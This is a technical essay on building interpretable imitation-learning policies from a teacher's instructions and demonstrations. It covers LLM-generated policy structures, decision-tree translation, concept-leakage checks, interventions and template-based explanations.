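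2. It describes the structure in an English paragraph. This is where it fills gaps. A teacher may say only that the car should try to stay in the middle of the road, which leaves open how an offset from the middle becomes a steering command.
3. It plans the connections. It goes through the variables in the order of computation and notes what each depends on, whether the dependence is positive or negative, and which operation to use. It also decides whether a formula needs a constant term. "Raw steer" has none, because the car should go straight when all three inputs are zero.
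4. It writes the policy as a model in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, which can run it and train its weights.

In *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge*, an earlier paper on the same kind of policy, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2025) found that without the plan in step three, the model sometimes left out connections.

The wording of an instruction can change the policy's structure considerably. One participant in InterPReT's user study asked the car to brake in proportion to its speed when a curve with a red and white barrier was ahead. The generated code multiplies the speed by the strength of the barrier signal and by a weight. Another participant asked the car to slow down at corners, and got a policy with one target speed for corners and another for straights. Both policies brake before a bend, but only the second sets an explicit corner speed that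 the participant could object to.

Participants wrote an average of 55 tokens (words or parts of words) each, so much of any policy's structure must come from the language model's knowledge of driving. This is convenient for the teacher, but she may mistake one of the model's defaults for something she asked for. The prompt for the 2025 experiments told the model to ask a question whenever the description was ambiguous. InterPReT's prompt doesn't include this request, and it doesn't ask the model to mark which parts came from the instructions. A builder could easily add both requests.

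### Setting and training the weights

The language model also sets the starting weights. It has already noted in its plan whether each variable raises or lowers the next one, and it turns these notes into rough numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Gradient descent then adjusts these weights to fit the demonstrations. Zhu's thesis reports that the starting values only need the right signs for training to be stable.

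Starting values matter more in a structured policy than in a conventional neural network. The units in a layer of a conventional network are interchangeable, so a good solution exists in many equivalent versions, and training can reach one of them from almost any start. In a structured policy, "target speed" cannot be swapped with "target heading", so a bad start can leave training stuck at weights that no small change improves, even though much better weights exist.

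The sign of a weight is easy to get wrong, however. Both papers by Zhu and colleagues use a spacecraft as an example, and both count a tilt to the left as positive. A craft to the right of its landing pad has to lean left to get back, so the weight on horizontal position in its target heading should be positive. The generated code in the 2025 paper correctly starts this weight at 0.1, but the example in InterPReT's prompt starts it at −0.5. The example only shows the language model what an answer looks like, so the error probably does little harm, but a teacher with no technical training would be even less likely than a researcher to notice a similar error in her own policy.

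Gradient descent cannot easily learn some numbers, such as the limits of a clipping operation, which cuts off values outside a range. The general definition in the thesis allows such operations. The program then tries a grid of values for the limits and trains the other weights for each combination, so two limits with ten candidate values each would take 100 rounds of training. InterPReT allows only operations that gradient descent can handle, so that the teacher does not have to wait that long.

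### When the teacher adds or removes something

InterPReT stores an agent as its current instructions, demonstrations, structure and weights. What it has to redo depends on what the teacher changes.

| The teacher adds or removes | Structure | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | Stays the same | Trained on the new set of demonstrations |
| An instruction | Written again from all current instructions | Trained on the existing demonstrations |

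She can also set an instruction or a demonstration aside and bring it back later. This works as she would expect for demonstrations, but it is less predictable for instructions, because the language model writes the new structure from scratch without access to the old one. An instruction about braking could therefore change how the policy steers, or rename an old variable.

Taking the instruction back may not restore the old policy, either. In the 2025 experiments, Zhu and colleagues fixed the random seed and set the temperature to zero to minimize variation in the model's output, but still got different code from the same prompt. They used GPT-4o and InterPReT uses GPT-5 mini, but a builder should not count on any hosted model to give the same output twice. It is safer to save every structure with the instructions that produced it and reload the old one when the teacher undoes a change.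 It would probably also help to show the model the previous structure and ask for the smallest change that satisfies the new instruction, although InterPReT does not do this.

### What the teacher reads

When the teacher asks for the agent's strategy, InterPReT shows her the English paragraph from step two. The language model writes this paragraph before training, so it contains nothing the policy learned from her demonstrations.

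The summary is still useful. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the summary shown to one participant listed the car's desired speed as 25 close to a sharp corner ("border=1") and 85 away from corners. The participant then asked for maximum speed if the road was straight or the corner was not sharp, adding "border<0.4" in brackets. The language model turned this into a comparison with 0.4 in the code. The participant had never seen the program, but had learned one of its variables from the summary and used it to set a threshold.

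Some numbers in the summary may no longer match the trained policy. InterPReT prompts the language model to make all weights trainable and to keep unexplained constants out of the calculation. If the model did so, 25 and 85 were only starting values, and training on a cautious driver's laps could have changed the 85 to 60 while the summary still showed 85. Training doesn't change the 0.4, because it is a fixed number in a yes-or-no comparison. A reader can't tell from the summary which numbers are fixed, but the builder can at least print the trained values beside the text.

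### Knowledge Informed Models

Before InterPReT, Zhu and colleagues tested Knowledge Informed Models (KIM), which are structured policies built from an expert's instructions. The expert writes one detailed description, GPT-4o turns it into a policy structure, and the policy is trained once, with no further conversation. The researchers compared KIM with conventional neural networks on two simulated tasks.

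In Lunar Lander, a craft must land softly on a pad. The policy observes eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and chooses between firing one of three engines and doing nothing. The demonstrations came from a hand-written program that succeeds in about 89% of attempts, and the researchers kept only its successful landings. KIM's policy had just 15 parameters. In the published code, gradient descent trains 13 of them, and the other two are the limits on the target heading.

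With the same demonstrations, KIM's success rate was at least 20% higher than that of a neural network of similar size, and at least 7% higher than that of a network with 25 times as many parameters. But the researchers wrote KIM's instructions by describing the program that produced the demonstrations, so the language model was almost translating that program's source code, while the networks had to work out the strategy from examples. The result shows how much a correct structure helps, and a teacher who knows her strategy less exactly should expect a smaller gain.

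Car Racing is closer to real teaching, since a researcher wrote the instructions and drove the demonstration laps with a game controller. KIM drove well after as few as two demonstrations, and it still beat a network with 200 times as many parameters when given more demonstrations. It also coped better with random disturbances to its actions. When the disturbances had a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, KIM kept about 65% of its reward, while the network lost far more.

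One of the instructions helps to explain this. The researcher had asked for less steering at high speed, and the language model wrote:

$$\text{steer} = w \times (\text{target heading} - \text{current heading}) \times (1 - \text{speed})$$

The maximum speed is 1. For any value of w, the same heading error produces one fifth as much steering at a speed of 0.9 as at 0.5. The network had to learn from the laps to steer less at higher speeds, and with two demonstrations it sometimes steered too hard and spun off the track.

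Zhu and colleagues also varied how they made the policy, using ten demonstrations each time. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Policy | Lunar Lander, success rate | Car Racing, reward |
|---|---|---|
| KIM | 0.891 (±0.184) | 921.6 (±10.3) |
| KIM with code written by a researcher | 0.880 (±0.086) | 922.0 (±7.9) |
| KIM with random starting weights | 0.702 (±0.390) | 824.4 (±79.9) |
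| The demonstrator | 0.890 | 913.5 (±10.9) |

With a description this detailed, GPT-4o's code did about as well as a researcher's, so the coding was not the weak point. Random starting weights reduced the success rate in Lunar Lander from 0.891 to 0.702. The standard deviation of 0.390 means that some of the ten trained policies landed reliably and others hardly ever did.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the language model's analysis of which factors raise or lower which others is vital for performance. That is plausible, but their test changed both the signs and the sizes of the starting weights. The language model's weights were mostly 0.1 or −0.1, whereas the random ones came from a standard normal distribution and were typically several times larger. Some of the drop in performance could be due to the larger weights. Randomizing only the signs and keeping the size at 0.1 would have been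 a cleaner test.

In Car Racing, the reward is 1,000 times the share of the track covered within 1,000 time steps, minus 0.1 for each step used. A car that finishes in time therefore gets at least 900. The car with random starting weights averaged 824, which means it often failed to finish. It was slow but seldom got lost, since it covered 99.9% of the track when it had 3,000 steps. The Car Racing figures in each row come from a single trained policy, so they provide little evidence of how often training goes wrong.

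KIM also scored slightly higher than the person who taught it. If both covered the whole track, the rewards correspond to about 784 steps for KIM and 865 for the researcher. Zhu and colleagues think the structure filtered out some of the mistakes in the laps.

The InterPReT paper tests more directly whether the teacher's words are needed. Zhu and colleagues used the instructions and demonstrations from their user study to train two alternatives. One used a structure that the language model had written without any instructions. The other used the instructions only to compute features, which then went into a conventional network. Cars trained with the full method had a higher average speed than cars trained with either alternative in every test condition. The comparison favours the full method somewhat, because participants had chosen their demonstrations while watching cars trained with it.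 Even so, the result is a good reason to ask the teacher for instructions as well as demonstrations, rather than let the language model design the structure alone.

### HAN2Tree: from a description to a decision tree

In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) also start from the teacher's words but turn them into a decision tree. Their translation model, HAN2Tree, chooses every test and action from a list of about 20 symbols fixed in advance for each task, rather than writing code.

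The researchers had to create their own training data. Crowd workers saw pictures and a description of a task, either a taxi deciding where to look for passengers or a car on a three-lane highway. Each worker filled in a tree with 15 blanks, using only tests and actions from a given list, and then described the tree in free text. The researchers discarded descriptions that did not match their trees and kept 200 for each task. They expanded these to 978 examples for the taxi and 998 for the highway by swapping in synonyms and translating the texts into another language and back. The descriptions average 81 and 92 words respectively, roughly ten times as long as the inputs in earlier collections for similar translation problems.

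HAN2Tree reads such a text in two stages. It first turns each word into a vector that reflects the words before it, and then combines the vectors of a sentence into one, giving more weight to important words:

$$s_i = \sum_t \alpha_{it} h_{it}, \qquad \alpha_{it} = \frac{\exp(h_{it}^{\top} W)}{\sum_j \exp(h_{ij}^{\top} W)}$$

Here h is the vector of word t in sentence i, W is a learned vector used to score the word, and s is the vector of the sentence. If three words score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The model then combines the sentence vectors in the same way. A decoder uses the result to build the tree from the root down. Whenever it predicts a test, it opens two branches and continues in each until it predicts an action.

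The researchers counted a translation as correct only if the whole tree matched:

| Translation model | Taxi | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, which writes the tree as a flat sequence | 75.5% | 59.7% |
| Seq2Tree, which has a branching decoder | 86.4% | 79.6% |
| Seq2Tree with the pretrained language model BERT | 83.9% | 75.3% |
| HAN2Tree | 87.0% | 80.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the branching decoder. HAN2Tree beats Seq2Tree by about one point or less, which is smaller than the variation between test runs. Any replication should also keep all paraphrases of a description together in either the training data or the test data, or the accuracy will come out too high.

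The highway figure means that about one description in five produces a wrong tree. Across all highway trees, 93% of the symbols were correct, so if the trees are of similar size, the 19% with mistakes have about a third of their symbols wrong on average. A teacher who sees her tree drawn out would probably notice so many errors.

The translated tree becomes a differentiable tree, which reinforcement learning then improves. Trees that started from a description began with a higher reward than randomly initialized ones and reached a higher maximum. However, Tambwekar and colleagues plotted only the best of 15 to 25 described trees, which makes the advantage look larger than a typical teacher would see. After training, the program hardens the tree and fills in a text template to explain it. A test can come to depend on several features during training, but hardening keeps only the one with the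 highest weight. If a test weighs one feature at 0.6 and another at 0.5, hardening drops the second, so the explanation describes a simpler rule than the one that earned the reward.

The fixed list makes translation accuracy measurable because every description has one correct tree. InterPReT has no correct answers to compare against, so Zhu and colleagues judged its structures by example and by how well the cars drove, but a car can drive well with a structure its teacher did not mean. With a fixed list, however, the teacher can't use a concept that the builder left out, and every new task needs a new list and a new set of descriptions. The workers also wrote their texts straight after filling in a tree, so the texts probably follow the tree's order more closely than ordinary instructions would. Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may drop on ordinary instructions.

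Someone building this now would do better to use a current language model for the translation. I would still use the fixed list for tasks with a small, stable vocabulary, and I would collect a few dozen descriptions whose correct trees are known to measure how often the model mistranslates them.

### Where the method stops working

Zhu names three assumptions behind structured policies: the teacher can put the relevant knowledge into words, a PyTorch model can represent a good policy, and the language model translates the words correctly.

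Teachers may not be able to put what they know into words. People can describe how to take a corner, but it is much harder to describe how to move politely through a crowd or how a four-legged robot should place its feet. Even clear instructions have a limited role in InterPReT, because they shape only the policy's structure, and the demonstrations alone set its weights. If the teacher says "go fast" but drives slowly, the policy learns her slow speed as the meaning of "fast", so she cannot ask it to go faster than she did.

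The policies also have no memory and compute each action from the current observation only. The participant who wanted the car to slow down at corners also asked for it to return to its previous speed afterwards, which would require the policy to remember the car's speed before the corner. The generated code uses a fixed target speed for straights instead. Zhu and colleagues present this code as an example of following instructions closely, and the car may well have driven as the participant hoped, but the code does not do what the instruction says. Policies of this kind also cannot perform tasks that require search or planning, and long chains of calculation, such as those for an arm with many joints, can make training numerically unstable.

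Finally, the language model can write correct code for something the teacher did not mean. It builds the structure from her instructions without checking it against her demonstrations, which is how training could give the damping weight in the wobbling car the wrong sign without any warning. Zhu suggests feeding the trained agent's behaviour back to the language model so that it can revise the structure.

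A misreading can also hide behind a sensible name. One participant wrote that a car on the edge of the track should move over so as not to go off. The language model created a variable called "edge proximity" and computed it as

$$\max(0,\ |\text{distance from the middle of the track}| - \text{half the track's width})$$

This variable is zero until the middle of the car crosses the edge of the track, then becomes positive. Unless training shrinks the stored width, it responds only after the car has done what the participant wanted to prevent. A summary that mentions "edge proximity" would make it seem that the policy implements the instruction correctly.

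## Checking that each variable means what its name says

A program that explains a policy repeats the variables' names, so one wrong name makes every sentence that uses it false, even if the arithmetic is right. Anyone who reads code could have found the fault in "edge proximity". Faults are harder to find when a neural network extracts the variable from an image, because no formula defines it. They are also harder to find when training changes the weights around a variable after someone has named it. The builder can compare a variable's values with the true ones, look for information that the name doesn't cover, change the value by hand, and compare the trained weights with the design. A variable can pass any of these checks and still fail another.

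### Accuracy

The builder collects a sample of situations, asks someone to label them with the correct values, and counts how often the variable matches the labels. The policy's performance can't replace this count. The DoorKey policy that Ye and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels earned 83% of the full reward even though 31% of its variable values were wrong. In DynamicObstacles, the policy they trained without using disagreement to choose images got almost every value right but earned only 58% of the full reward.

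A useless variable can still have high average accuracy. If 95% of a track is straight, a "corner ahead" variable that is stuck at zero agrees with the labels 95% of the time. The builder should therefore count errors separately for each variable, and for corners and straights. Numerical variables also need a tolerance. Ye and colleagues accepted a position in Boxing if it was within five pixels of the label, but in Pong they counted only exact matches, so the error rates for the two games are not comparable.

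The sample should include situations unlike the training data, because ordinary data cannot separate two quantities that always move together. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of more than 99% between their heights. A variable called "ball height" that tracked the paddle instead would look almost perfect in normal play, but it would fail in one of their modified versions of the game, where the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball.

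In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found signs of a similar problem in models trained on bird photographs. They used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a variable. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. In these data, all birds of a species have the same labels, so a network could predict the wing pattern correctly just by recognizing the species. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency maps may not suit this purpose. Testing the network on photographs of birds with wings unusual for their species would be more direct.

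For a driving policy, the builder can start the car sideways, at the edge of the track, or on a track it has never driven. Zhu tested how well the cars drove from 46 unusual starts on the training track and on ten new tracks. The same starts would work for checking variables.

Some variables have no correct value to compare against. For example, nobody can label a situation with the policy's "desired speed", because that quantity exists only inside the policy. The builder has to check such variables by intervening on them.

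### Leakage

A variable can agree with every label and still carry more than its name says. Suppose a network extracts "corner ahead" from a camera image. Its value is 0 on straights, 0.9 before left corners and 0.7 before right corners. If any value above 0.5 counts as a corner, the variable is 100% accurate. But a later layer can get the direction of the corner from the gap between 0.9 and 0.7. Let it steer by 10 × (value − 0.8) whenever the value is above 0.5, where 1 is full left and −1 is full right:

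| Road | Value | Steering | Rounded value | Steering after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left corner | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2, cut to 1 |
| Right corner | 0.7 | −1 | 1 | 2, cut to 1 |

The car drives correctly until someone rounds the variable, and then it turns left at every right-hand corner. Before the rounding, a program would have explained a right turn with "There is a corner ahead, so the policy steers right." A teacher who read this could not have predicted which way the car would turn at the next corner.

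Researchers first studied leakage in image classifiers. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compared three ways of training a network g that extracts the variables and a network f that uses them. In independent training, f learns from the correct values of the variables. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's outputs. In joint training, g and f learn together, so the final task also shapes the variables.

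Margeloiu and colleagues tested all three on knee x-rays by predicting the severity of arthritis from one clinical variable at a time. A predictor given the variable's correct value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the variable. Jointly trained networks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their single variable must have contained information beyond the clinical finding it was named after. The independently trained networks did about as well as the predictor given the correct values.

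Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage does not require joint training. They removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained g to give the probability that a digit was a four and the probability that it was a five. The correct answer was always no, which carries no information about whether a digit is odd or even. They then trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using g's probabilities, and it got 69% right, where guessing would get 50%. The probability g gives that a digit is a four depends on how much the digit looks like a four, which differs between, say, a nine and a zero.

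These results apply to policies that start from pixels. LICORICE uses sequential training, in which g is trained on labels and frozen before f learns, so it could leak information if g passes probabilities to f. INSIGHT deserves more suspicion because the reward can adjust the network that supplies the coordinates, as in joint training. A structured policy whose inputs come straight from a simulator is safer, because each variable is computed by a formula that shows all its inputs.

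Rounding is a quick test, and researchers have since developed measures of how much leaks. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures what the soft values reveal about the outcome beyond what the hard, yes-or-no values reveal. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare the network's values with the correct ones. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for variable i is

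$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here ĉ is the network's value, c is the correct value, and y is the outcome, which for a policy could be the teacher's action. H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits, and I is the number of bits by which knowing the variable reduces it. Suppose half of the situations in the driving example are straights, a quarter are left corners and a quarter are right corners. The uncertainty about which way to steer is 1.5 bits. Knowing only whether there is a corner removes 1 bit, but the values 0.9 and 0.7 remove all 1.5. The score is 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33, and rounding the network's values reduces it to zero. A companion score measures the extra information that the variables carry about one another in the same way.

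Experiments by Parisini and colleagues show why accuracy is not enough. They compared two networks that classified synthetic images of shapes, both with perfect accuracy on the variables and on the task. When they replaced the variables with their correct values, one network did as well as before, while the other's task accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is a useful warning but can miss cases.

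A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0017 for one type of network, which scores low because it bypasses its variables and predicts the outcome from the image. The builder has to confirm that the action depends on the variables before trusting a low score.

Calculating mutual information takes some expertise. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) suggests a simpler comparison. The builder trains one classifier to predict the outcome from the network's values and another to predict it from the correct values. If the first classifier is more accurate, the network's values leak. The choice of classifier matters, however. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that it affects how stable their own leakage measure is. They tested that measure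 mostly on synthetic data.

Parisini and colleagues also looked for the causes of leakage. One is a format that can hold more information than the labels need, such as a probability for a yes-or-no variable. Another is giving the labels too little weight in training. Leaving out variables that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and making f too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine. The driving example lacks a variable for the direction of the corner, so encoding the direction in "corner ahead" can reduce the training error.

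### Intervention

In an intervention, the builder sets one variable by hand, leaves the others alone, and sees what happens to the action. The builder should write down what effect the variable's name implies before running the test, since almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards.

For example, the constant-speed controller has a "desired speed" of 60, but training could equally well have produced a desired speed of 120 and a weight of 0.5 on the connection from there to "speed difference". Since 0.5 × 120 is 60, the car would drive exactly as before, and no one could detect the change from the demonstrations. But the explanation would give the desired speed as 120.

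To test whether "desired speed" is an accurate name, the builder sets that variable to the car's current speed, say 40. Both pedals should then be at zero, and with the original weights they are. With the altered weights, the difference is 0.5 × 40 − 40 = −20, so the policy brakes at 0.2. Holding the weight on that connection at 1 during training prevents the problem.

Other failures are easier to spot. If setting "corner ahead" to 1 on a straight makes the car turn left as well as slow down, the variable also encodes a direction. If nothing changes, the variable may not matter in that situation, or the information may reach the action by another route, so the builder should repeat the test in other situations. A strange action is only weak evidence against the name if the setting creates an impossible combination, such as a corner ahead on a road with no curvature.

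The builder can also test many variables at once. Ye and colleagues changed each variable at random 20% of the time in three of their environments and added noise to the variables in a fourth. The reward dropped, then recovered as they restored more of the variables to their correct values, as it should if f uses the variables as their names suggest. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses a similar test for leakage in policies, replacing each agent's estimates with the correct values from the environment.

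Parisini and colleagues treat it as proof of leakage if an ordinary concept bottleneck performs worse when given the correct values for its variables, but they found that a network can pass this test and still leak. The test is even less reliable for concept embedding models, which represent each variable by a list of numbers and are often trained with interventions. On the bird photographs, these models were about as accurate after researchers had removed up to 90% of the named variables, so the names cannot account for most of the information the models used.

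### Role

The wobbling race car in Zhu's thesis had a different fault. Its angular velocity came straight from the simulator, so it was accurate and correctly named, but the policy used it badly.

The weight between angular velocity and steering was meant to be negative, to damp the wobble, but training on laps with corners made it positive. A planned sign only sets a weight's starting value, and training can change the sign. Zhu concludes that the teacher has to monitor the training closely and work out the cause of poor performance herself.

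Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose the policy's steering is just w × angular velocity. The demonstrations contain ten moments on straights, where the car rotates at 0.2 and the teacher steers at −0.1 to stop it, and two moments in corners, where the car rotates at 0.6 and she steers at 0.5. The value of w with the smallest squared error is

$$w = \frac{10 \times 0.2 \times (-0.1) + 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.5}{10 \times 0.2^2 + 2 \times 0.6^2} = \frac{0.4}{1.12} \approx 0.36$$

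Ten of the twelve moments show damping, but the two corners outweigh them because their numbers are larger. On the straights, the policy now steers 0.07 in the direction of the rotation, whereas the teacher steered 0.1 against it.

If we add a variable called "curvature", which is 1 in the corners and 0 on the straights, the best fit becomes 0.8 × curvature − 0.5 × angular velocity. This reproduces all twelve actions exactly and gives angular velocity the right sign. A wrong sign may mean that the policy lacks another variable or uses it badly. Something like this may have happened in Zhu's car, and a builder who finds a flipped sign should look for a missing variable before blaming the demonstrations.

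A program can easily find flipped signs by comparing the signs of the trained weights with those in the language model's plan. It should check every connection, not just the overall effect on the action. If training reverses both the weight into a variable and the weight out of it, the car drives as before, but the variable now means the opposite of its name. But a flipped sign is not always a fault. In the example in InterPReT's prompt, one weight started with the wrong sign, so reversing it during training would have corrected the mistake.

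To judge how much a variable affects the action, the builder has to multiply its weight by its range. A weight of 0.3 on an offset that varies by 0.5 moves the steering by 0.15, while a weight of 2 on a quantity that varies by 0.01 moves it by only 0.02. If a variable hardly affects the action, the explanation should not present it as a reason.

Decision trees have no such weights, but you can see each variable's role in their tests. Delfosse and colleagues examined a tree for playing Pong that compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Its variables were all named accurately, but no human player would use them this way.

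### What the remedies cost

The best remedy for leakage is to add a variable for the information that is leaking. Parisini and colleagues advise training f on the correct values first. If even a complex f performs poorly, the set of variables is incomplete. In the driving example, this test would show that "corner ahead" is not enough to predict which way the teacher steers, and the builder could add "corner direction". The drawback is another variable to label and to mention in the explanation.

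Hard concepts pass on only yes or no, so they can leak much less information. But performance drops if the set of variables is incomplete. When Parisini and colleagues removed a significant share of the variables from five datasets, the accuracy that f could reach with correct values fell from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. Rounding also treats 0.51 and 0.99 as the same, and it suits a yes-or-no variable far better than a speed. Some information may still leak, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no variables can together reveal a lot about an image.

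*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recovers some of the lost uncertainty. It runs g repeatedly with random parts switched off, rounds each output, and averages the predictions. This removed the leakage in the paper's experiments, but the repeated runs take time, and a simulated race car needs 25 decisions a second. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead keeps the soft values and trains each one to hold all the information about its concept and as little else as possible. The builder still has to measure whether the training succeeded.

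If a weight has the wrong sign, the builder can constrain it. Writing the weight as −eᵘ and training u keeps it negative whatever the demonstrations contain. In the example with twelve moments and no curvature variable, this pushes the weight towards zero and raises the squared error by about a third. The policy stops amplifying the wobble but does not damp it. Training cannot correct a mistaken constraint, so this method is only suitable where the teacher is sure of the sign.

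Zhu mentions that a teacher can set a weight directly. He also proposes letting her mark a demonstration as an example of one part of the task, so that training adjusts only that part of the policy. Fitting the weight to only the ten moments on the straights would give −0.5, the damping she showed.

Adding unnamed variables lets the policy represent information that the named ones don't cover. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing a network to rely only on its named variables can reduce performance substantially. The unnamed variables are also meant to keep extra information out of the named ones, but this failed in a test by Mahinpei and colleagues. They built a task that depended on three unrelated yes-or-no facts, named two of them, and left one variable free for the third. The free variable did not reliably capture the third fact, and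 the named variables still carried information beyond their names.

Parisini and colleagues add that a network may come to rely so heavily on the route through unnamed variables that the named ones hardly affect its actions. Delfosse and colleagues left such a route out of SCoBots to keep the policy understandable. A builder who needs one should hold the unnamed variables at their average values and count how often the action changes. If it changes in 30% of situations, the teacher needs to know that the named variables alone cannot explain the action in those cases.

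## Turning the structure into sentences

Once the variables' names match what they represent, the builder can start to write about them. The builder has to choose which question to answer, which part of the policy to take the answer from, and who or what writes the words.

A teacher may want to know why the policy took an action, why it did not take a different one, or how it acts in general. The answers sit in different parts of the structure:

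| Question | In a decision tree | In a structured policy |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it brake? | The tests on the decision path | The values and weights that produced the brake setting |
| Why didn't it accelerate? | The test where the path to "accelerate" branches off | The smallest change in an observation that would open the accelerator |
| When does it brake? | Every path that ends in "brake" | The formula for the brake, and the range in which it is above zero |

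The words can come from a language model or from a template, a sentence with blanks that a program fills in. InterPReT uses a language model to write its summary before training, but most other methods start from the finished policy.

### One path in three styles

Suppose a car drives by this small tree:

```
corner within 20 m?
    no:  accelerate
    yes: speed above 50?
             no:  coast
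             yes: brake
```

With a corner 15 m ahead and a speed of 62, the path is "corner within 20 m, speed above 50, so brake". A template turns it into:

> The policy brakes because there is a corner within 20 m and the speed is above 50.

This sentence is as accurate as the variable names, because the program only copies the path. The sentence also gives the teacher both thresholds, so she can object to the 50.

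If she asks why the car didn't accelerate, the program compares this path with the one that leads to "accelerate". They separate at the first test:

> The policy would have accelerated if the nearest corner had been more than 20 m away.

The speed is missing because it makes no difference to this question. If she had asked why the car didn't coast, the answer would have mentioned the speed and left out the corner. Contrastive sentences are often shorter than the full path for this reason, but the program has to know which alternative she has in mind. Saulières notes that explanations of what would have to change are still under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

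A language model that reads the same path might write:

> There is a corner just ahead and the car is doing more than 50, so the policy brakes *to avoid sliding off*.

The clause in italics is not in the path, because the tree has no variable for grip and does not predict slides. The error is hard to spot because the clause may well be true of the teacher, whose driving the tree imitates. If she believes it of the policy, she will expect the car to brake earlier on a wet track, but it will start braking at 20 m in any weather. The sentence also replaces 20 m, a number she might have wanted to change, with "just ahead".

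### Templates and logical simplification

A program can shorten a long path before it fills in the template. If the path requires the speed to be above 30 and later above 50, the first test is redundant. The program needs to keep only the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each variable. A path with 31 tests on five numerical variables therefore shrinks to at most ten limits and still covers exactly the same cases.

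"When does it brake?" is harder to answer, because the policy may brake in thousands of states. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) describe these states with named predicates, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the corner is near", and then shorten the description.

Take three predicates for the car: C for a corner within 20 m, F for a speed above 50, and B for a barrier beside the road. The program collects the states in which the policy braked and writes down which predicates were true. Suppose it finds two combinations, one with a barrier and one without. Since the policy brakes either way, the barrier drops out:

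$$(C \land F \land B) \lor (C \land F \land \lnot B) = C \land F$$

The template gives "The policy brakes when a corner is within 20 m and the speed is above 50." Standard procedures such as the Quine–McCluskey algorithm simplify the conditions for larger sets of predicates, but the number of combinations doubles with each predicate, so ten predicates have 1,024 combinations.

States missing from the recordings can make the simplified formula too short. If the car never approached a corner slowly during recording, the recordings contain no example of what the policy does then. Simplification procedures can fill such gaps in whichever way gives the shortest formula, which here is C alone. The sentence becomes "The policy brakes when a corner is within 20 m", which fits every recorded state but is false at a speed of 40. A builder with a readable tree can avoid this by simplifying the tree's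 paths instead of the recordings. Otherwise, the text should at least begin with "In the situations recorded".

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that Hayes and Shah compared their descriptions with experts' descriptions in discrete, continuous and multi-agent tasks. It also classifies the content of such descriptions, and finds actions, features and contrasts but no causes or later actions.

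### Causal chains

Madumal and colleagues introduced action influence models in 2020 to explain what an action is for. An action influence model is a graph of causes and effects in the environment. Each arrow belongs to an action, and an equation estimates how strongly that action changes the variable at the arrow's end. The last variables in the graph earn reward. To explain an action, a program starts at the variable the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. It reports the first variable, the last variable before the rewards, and the rewards.

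*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent can build supply depots, build barracks, train marines or attack. Depots and barracks help it have more units, which help it destroy the enemy's units and buildings. If someone asks why it trained marines instead of building barracks, the template produces the answer that training marines is more desirable because it gives the agent more units, and the goal is to destroy more of the enemy's units.

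The paper points out a serious weakness of this method. The equations describe the environment, so the explanation gives a reason why the action would be a good idea, which may differ from why the agent chose it. To bring the policy back in, the paper trains a decision tree on the agent's recorded states and actions and combines it with the graph:

1. The program follows the tree to the chosen action and notes the variables it tests on the way.
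2. It follows the causal chain from the action to the rewards.
3. It keeps only the tested variables that also lie on the chain, and adds the rewards.

In one example, the agent builds a supply depot. The tree has tested the number of units (4) and the number of barracks (1). Barracks are not on the chain from depots to rewards, so the explanation mentions only the 4 units and the goal.

Step three tidies the text but can hide faults. The tree tested the number of barracks, whether or not it should have, and the filter removes that fact. The Pong tree that Delfosse and colleagues examined relied on the height of the opponent's paddle, which probably doesn't belong in a sensible causal chain for hitting the ball. The filter would then delete the fact the teacher most needed to read. It would be safer to keep such a test in the text and add that it has no known effect on the goal.

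The tree in this method is a small surrogate with as many leaves as there are actions. With four actions, it has at most three tests, which keeps the sentences short. But if each action has only one leaf, the tree cannot represent a policy that brakes for corners and, separately, for obstacles. The tree predicted the agent's action 97% of the time in StarCraft II and 68% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker. Removing the limit on the tree's size raised accuracy only to 69% for the walker and lowered it to 86% for StarCraft II.

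For a "why not" question, the program moves a tested variable just past its threshold and runs the tree again. In the paper's example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The threshold is two, so the program tries 1.99 barracks, and the tree chooses to build barracks. The explanation contrasts 3 with 1.99, which a template for human readers should turn into "if there had been two barracks or fewer".

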